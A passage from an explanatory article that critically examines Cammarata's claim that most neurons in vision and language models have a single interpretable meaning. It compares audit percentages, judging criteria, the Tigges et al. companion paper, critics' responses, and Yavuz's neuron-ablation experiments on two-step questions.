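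Cammarata also withdraws his interpretation of the circuit he and Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. If the network were storing "car" in this combination of neurons, something later in the network should recover it, as a later neuron could recover "social security" from three mixed neurons. He reports that nothing does. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of this form.

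Cammarata's broadest evidence about vision comes from retraining all of InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept its size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He judges 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons in this version easy to interpret.

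He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has several for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things together, the smallest versions should instead have had the most mixed neurons.

This is a good argument against superposition as the main explanation for InceptionV1, if other people agree about which neurons are easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into 1,000 categories, but a language model has to represent far more concepts, many of them rare, and superposition should affect rare features most. The case for superposition in language models is also based largely on two-word phrases, and the cat-and-car neuron is not evidence about those.

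### Three percentages

The figures that have attracted the most attention are for language models. Hindustan Times reported the figures from the 2026 audit of GPT-2 XL, and the others are in Cammarata's essay.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Cammarata, with modern AI tools | Goodfire, partly with an automated tool |
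| Criterion | GPT-4's description passes the project's most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

In Qwen3-32B, another 7% or so of the poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

The bottom row rises from 1.7% to 70% to 90%, but the first increase must come entirely from better tools, a different judge and a different criterion. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so its neurons can't have become cleaner.

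The 2023 figure already depended heavily on the criterion. Descriptions scored at least 0.8 for 0.3% of neurons, about a fifth of the share that passed the most generous measure. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that some neurons might represent a single concept that people have no word for.

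The 70% for GPT-2 XL is a share of neurons, while the 90% for Qwen3-32B is a share of poles. GPT-2 XL's neurons aren't gated and their activations can barely go below zero, so each neuron has in effect a single pole. Qwen3-32B's neurons have two. If 90% of poles had one main meaning and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one main meaning in only 81% of neurons. Even then, a neuron might respond to colors with its positive pole and to weekdays with its negative one. It would count as two successes in an audit of poles, but a researcher who counted whole neurons could reasonably call it polysemantic.

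With 500 randomly chosen neurons, a result of 70% has a margin of error from sampling of about four percentage points. A second judge with a stricter idea of "one main meaning" could easily change the result by more than that.

Cammarata acknowledges much of this, writing that the share for Qwen3-32B depends on how many weak activations one counts, which layers one looks at and what one views as one thing. He included an overall number because early reviewers felt lost without one. He also gives a figure of about 97% for the sets of neurons he has examined most closely, but the criterion changes again. He considers only strong activations and counts any neuron that isn't an arbitrary mixture, so a neuron with three related jobs would count even though it doesn't have one main job.

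### When are several responses one concept?

Nanda's main objection is that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata partly answers this in the essay. He thinks that exactly what counts as "one thing" matters little, and that why things share a neuron matters much more.

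Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of the "do it yourself" neuron's 100 strongest firings are on "diy", 25 are on "do it yourself", and 15 are on "iy" in unrelated words such as "Riyadh".

| Description | Firings covered |
|---|---|
| The word "diy" | 60 |
| The letters "iy" | 75 |
| Do-it-yourself projects, however written | 85 |
| A list of all three patterns | 100 |

The evaluators who studied softmax linear units marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. This neuron would pass because the third description meets that cutoff. Voita and colleagues required a token detector's tokens to account for at least 95% of its firings, and this neuron would fail a cutoff that strict. Two judges using different cutoffs could therefore agree about all 100 firings and still reach opposite verdicts, each correct by its own standard.

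Which standard is better depends on the purpose. The loose judge's answer is more useful for studying whether networks pack unrelated things together, because the neuron responds to "Riyadh" for a reason. But if a company used the neuron to detect conversations about home repairs, 15 of every 100 detections would be false, and knowing why the neuron responds to "Riyadh" wouldn't stop it from doing so. Suppressing the neuron instead might also make the model worse at writing about Saudi Arabia.

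Both judges could still be wrong about whether the responses are related at all. To check this, researchers could mix responses from two randomly chosen neurons and measure how often judges call the mixture related. If judges did so nearly as often as for a single neuron's responses, a figure of 90% would be much less impressive.

Cammarata connects the Titanic neuron's other activations to the ship in two ways, one convincing and one doubtful. An automated tool had assigned the neuron some functions that seemed unrelated to the ship. Cammarata found that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it only looked at the preceding text. Anyone can check this by reading the next word. The neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, which he counts as related. This connection depends much more on the judge, because steam engines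 are as related to railways, cotton mills and coal mines as they are to the Titanic.

### The technical follow-up

Tigges and four coauthors, including Cammarata, published their companion paper on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and relies less on people's judgment of what belongs together. The paper lists three ways neurons could have been a bad unit of study. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might take extreme values on inputs too varied to describe briefly, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire.

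Their first experiment set the weakest 92.2% of the expert layers' activations to zero in each forward pass, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, for instance, perplexity would rise by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

These results justify concentrating on strong activations, but the top 3% of a neuron's activations can still cover far more text than a rare concept appears in. The average loss can also be small even when the effect on a rare behavior is large.

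The second part of the work looks for related functions instead of related meanings. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation in a given passage and which later neurons use its output. They then clustered these small circuits into what they call modes. Two passages with nothing obvious in common belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. By this definition, the Llama neuron that promotes "John" in unrelated contexts might have a single mode.

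Most of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for the overwhelming share of the neuron's causal effect. The others usually have only a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

Analyzing modes addresses Nanda's first objection better than the audits do, because it depends on how the network uses a neuron and not only on how its examples look to a reader. It still requires judgment about how similar two circuits must be to share a mode, and how large a share of the effect counts as overwhelming. One of the neurons responds to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. A lenient judge could call this one concept, either because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters or because Colorado has tornadoes,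 but the analysis by modes counts them separately.

In the third part, AI research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Three of the tests of these descriptions are as follows:

- **Detection.** A judge model reads the description and predicts whether a passage activates the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicts the neuron's activation token by token, where activations are high. These predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
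- **Input synthesis.** The judge writes new text to activate the neuron. This text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Like a high AUC, a high detection score can coexist with many false positives when a neuron rarely fires strongly. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, a judge that correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest would wrongly flag more than 50 passages for every one it flagged correctly. Random text also contains few passages that are close to the neuron's concept but don't activate it, so the test would seldom reveal that a description is slightly too broad.

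Simulation is a harder test, and a better one than the correlation OpenAI used in 2023, because it weights errors by how much they harm the model's predictions. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible reconstruction would undo 0.08 of this. A score of 73% means that the simulated activations undo about 0.058. The remaining 27% of the restorable damage could come from a missing mode or from wrong activation strengths.

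Input synthesis shows that a description includes something that activates the neuron, but not that the description is complete. For example, someone who knew only that the Colorado neuron responds to Colorado could write text that activated it very strongly without learning that it also responds to tornadoes.

The choice of model may also have improved the results. In the bigram test, neurons in a mixture-of-experts Gemma model did much better than those in an ordinary one. Cammarata reports that the two kinds of model look roughly similar in his audits, and that he found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3. However, the detailed measurements in the companion paper come from one fairly small mixture-of-experts model.

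### From described neurons to an understood model

Nanda also worries that neuron descriptions are incomplete, and this worry would remain even if 90% of them were exactly right. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and therefore about 105 billion pairs of them, and labels for individual neurons don't describe what any pair does together.

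Errors also accumulate across neurons. Suppose a behavior depends on 20 neurons and each description has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 descriptions are right is about 12%. If each description has a 97% chance of being right, that rises to about 54%. Redundancy between neurons may make some of these errors harmless, but a rare response left out of a description may be the one that matters in an unusual situation.

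Cammarata says the descriptions aren't independent. He compares interpretability to a crossword, where each answer constrains the ones that cross it, so the work gets easier as the grid fills up. He therefore expects that understanding a whole network may be easier than finding only the parts people worry about. He thinks "deception", for example, is a useful starting point but probably consists of smaller pieces that nobody will recognise without studying the network around them. He also argues that bigger models help because their neurons are narrower and easier to identify.

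This is a prediction about how research will go. In its strongest version, which he calls highly speculative, studying neurons and circuits directly might be most of what researchers need. He was less guarded when he announced the essay. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes him as expecting that ambitious interpretability "will be solved by the time we need it most".

Mowshowitz calls the work a solid contribution that is overstated in some ways. He points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, and he doesn't think the essay shows that interpretability will soon be solved, let alone alignment. Cammarata concedes much of the first point in his caveats about a single score. On the second, they differ mainly in how much weight they give to Cammarata's speculation.

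Other reactions concerned the essay's importance more than its evidence. A post that Mowshowitz quotes puts Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was "fine", while some OpenAI employees were describing it as historic. One of those employees, Dean Ball, was more careful in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons and wrong about what follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, responded with a parable instead of accepting the conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. Mowshowitz interprets him as slightly less pessimistic than before. Cammarata's label of "highly speculative" is the most relevant reply to all of them, since it is a concession that clean neurons might not be enough.

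### The Lion King neurons

One of Cammarata's examples tests neurons as a group instead of only describing them one at a time. Asked a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", the film's villain. The model apparently has to go from the film to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. When Cammarata removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when he removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

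The experiment shows that the group matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what else such results can show, using other neurons in much smaller models. From 20 two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King*, Yavuz kept those that each model could answer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those they have when the model answers only the first step, such as naming the film's main character. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

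| Model | Answers that changed to the first step | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* | Questions where separate subsets each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last two columns use a slightly easier criterion, that the model prefers the first step to the correct answer. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect, so in this respect the results support Cammarata's example. But changing the whole group was rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer, so reporting either one as "the" mechanism would have missed the other. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

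The groups had similar effects when Yavuz reworded a question and much weaker effects on other questions, which suggests they carry something specific. However, replacing their activations with ones from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

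In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3 0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded and new questions. But the neurons' activations were almost the same whichever city was the answer, and replacing them with activations from a question about a different city changed almost nothing. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. The zeroing results alone could easily have been misread as evidence that these are capital-city neurons the model uses to recall capitals.
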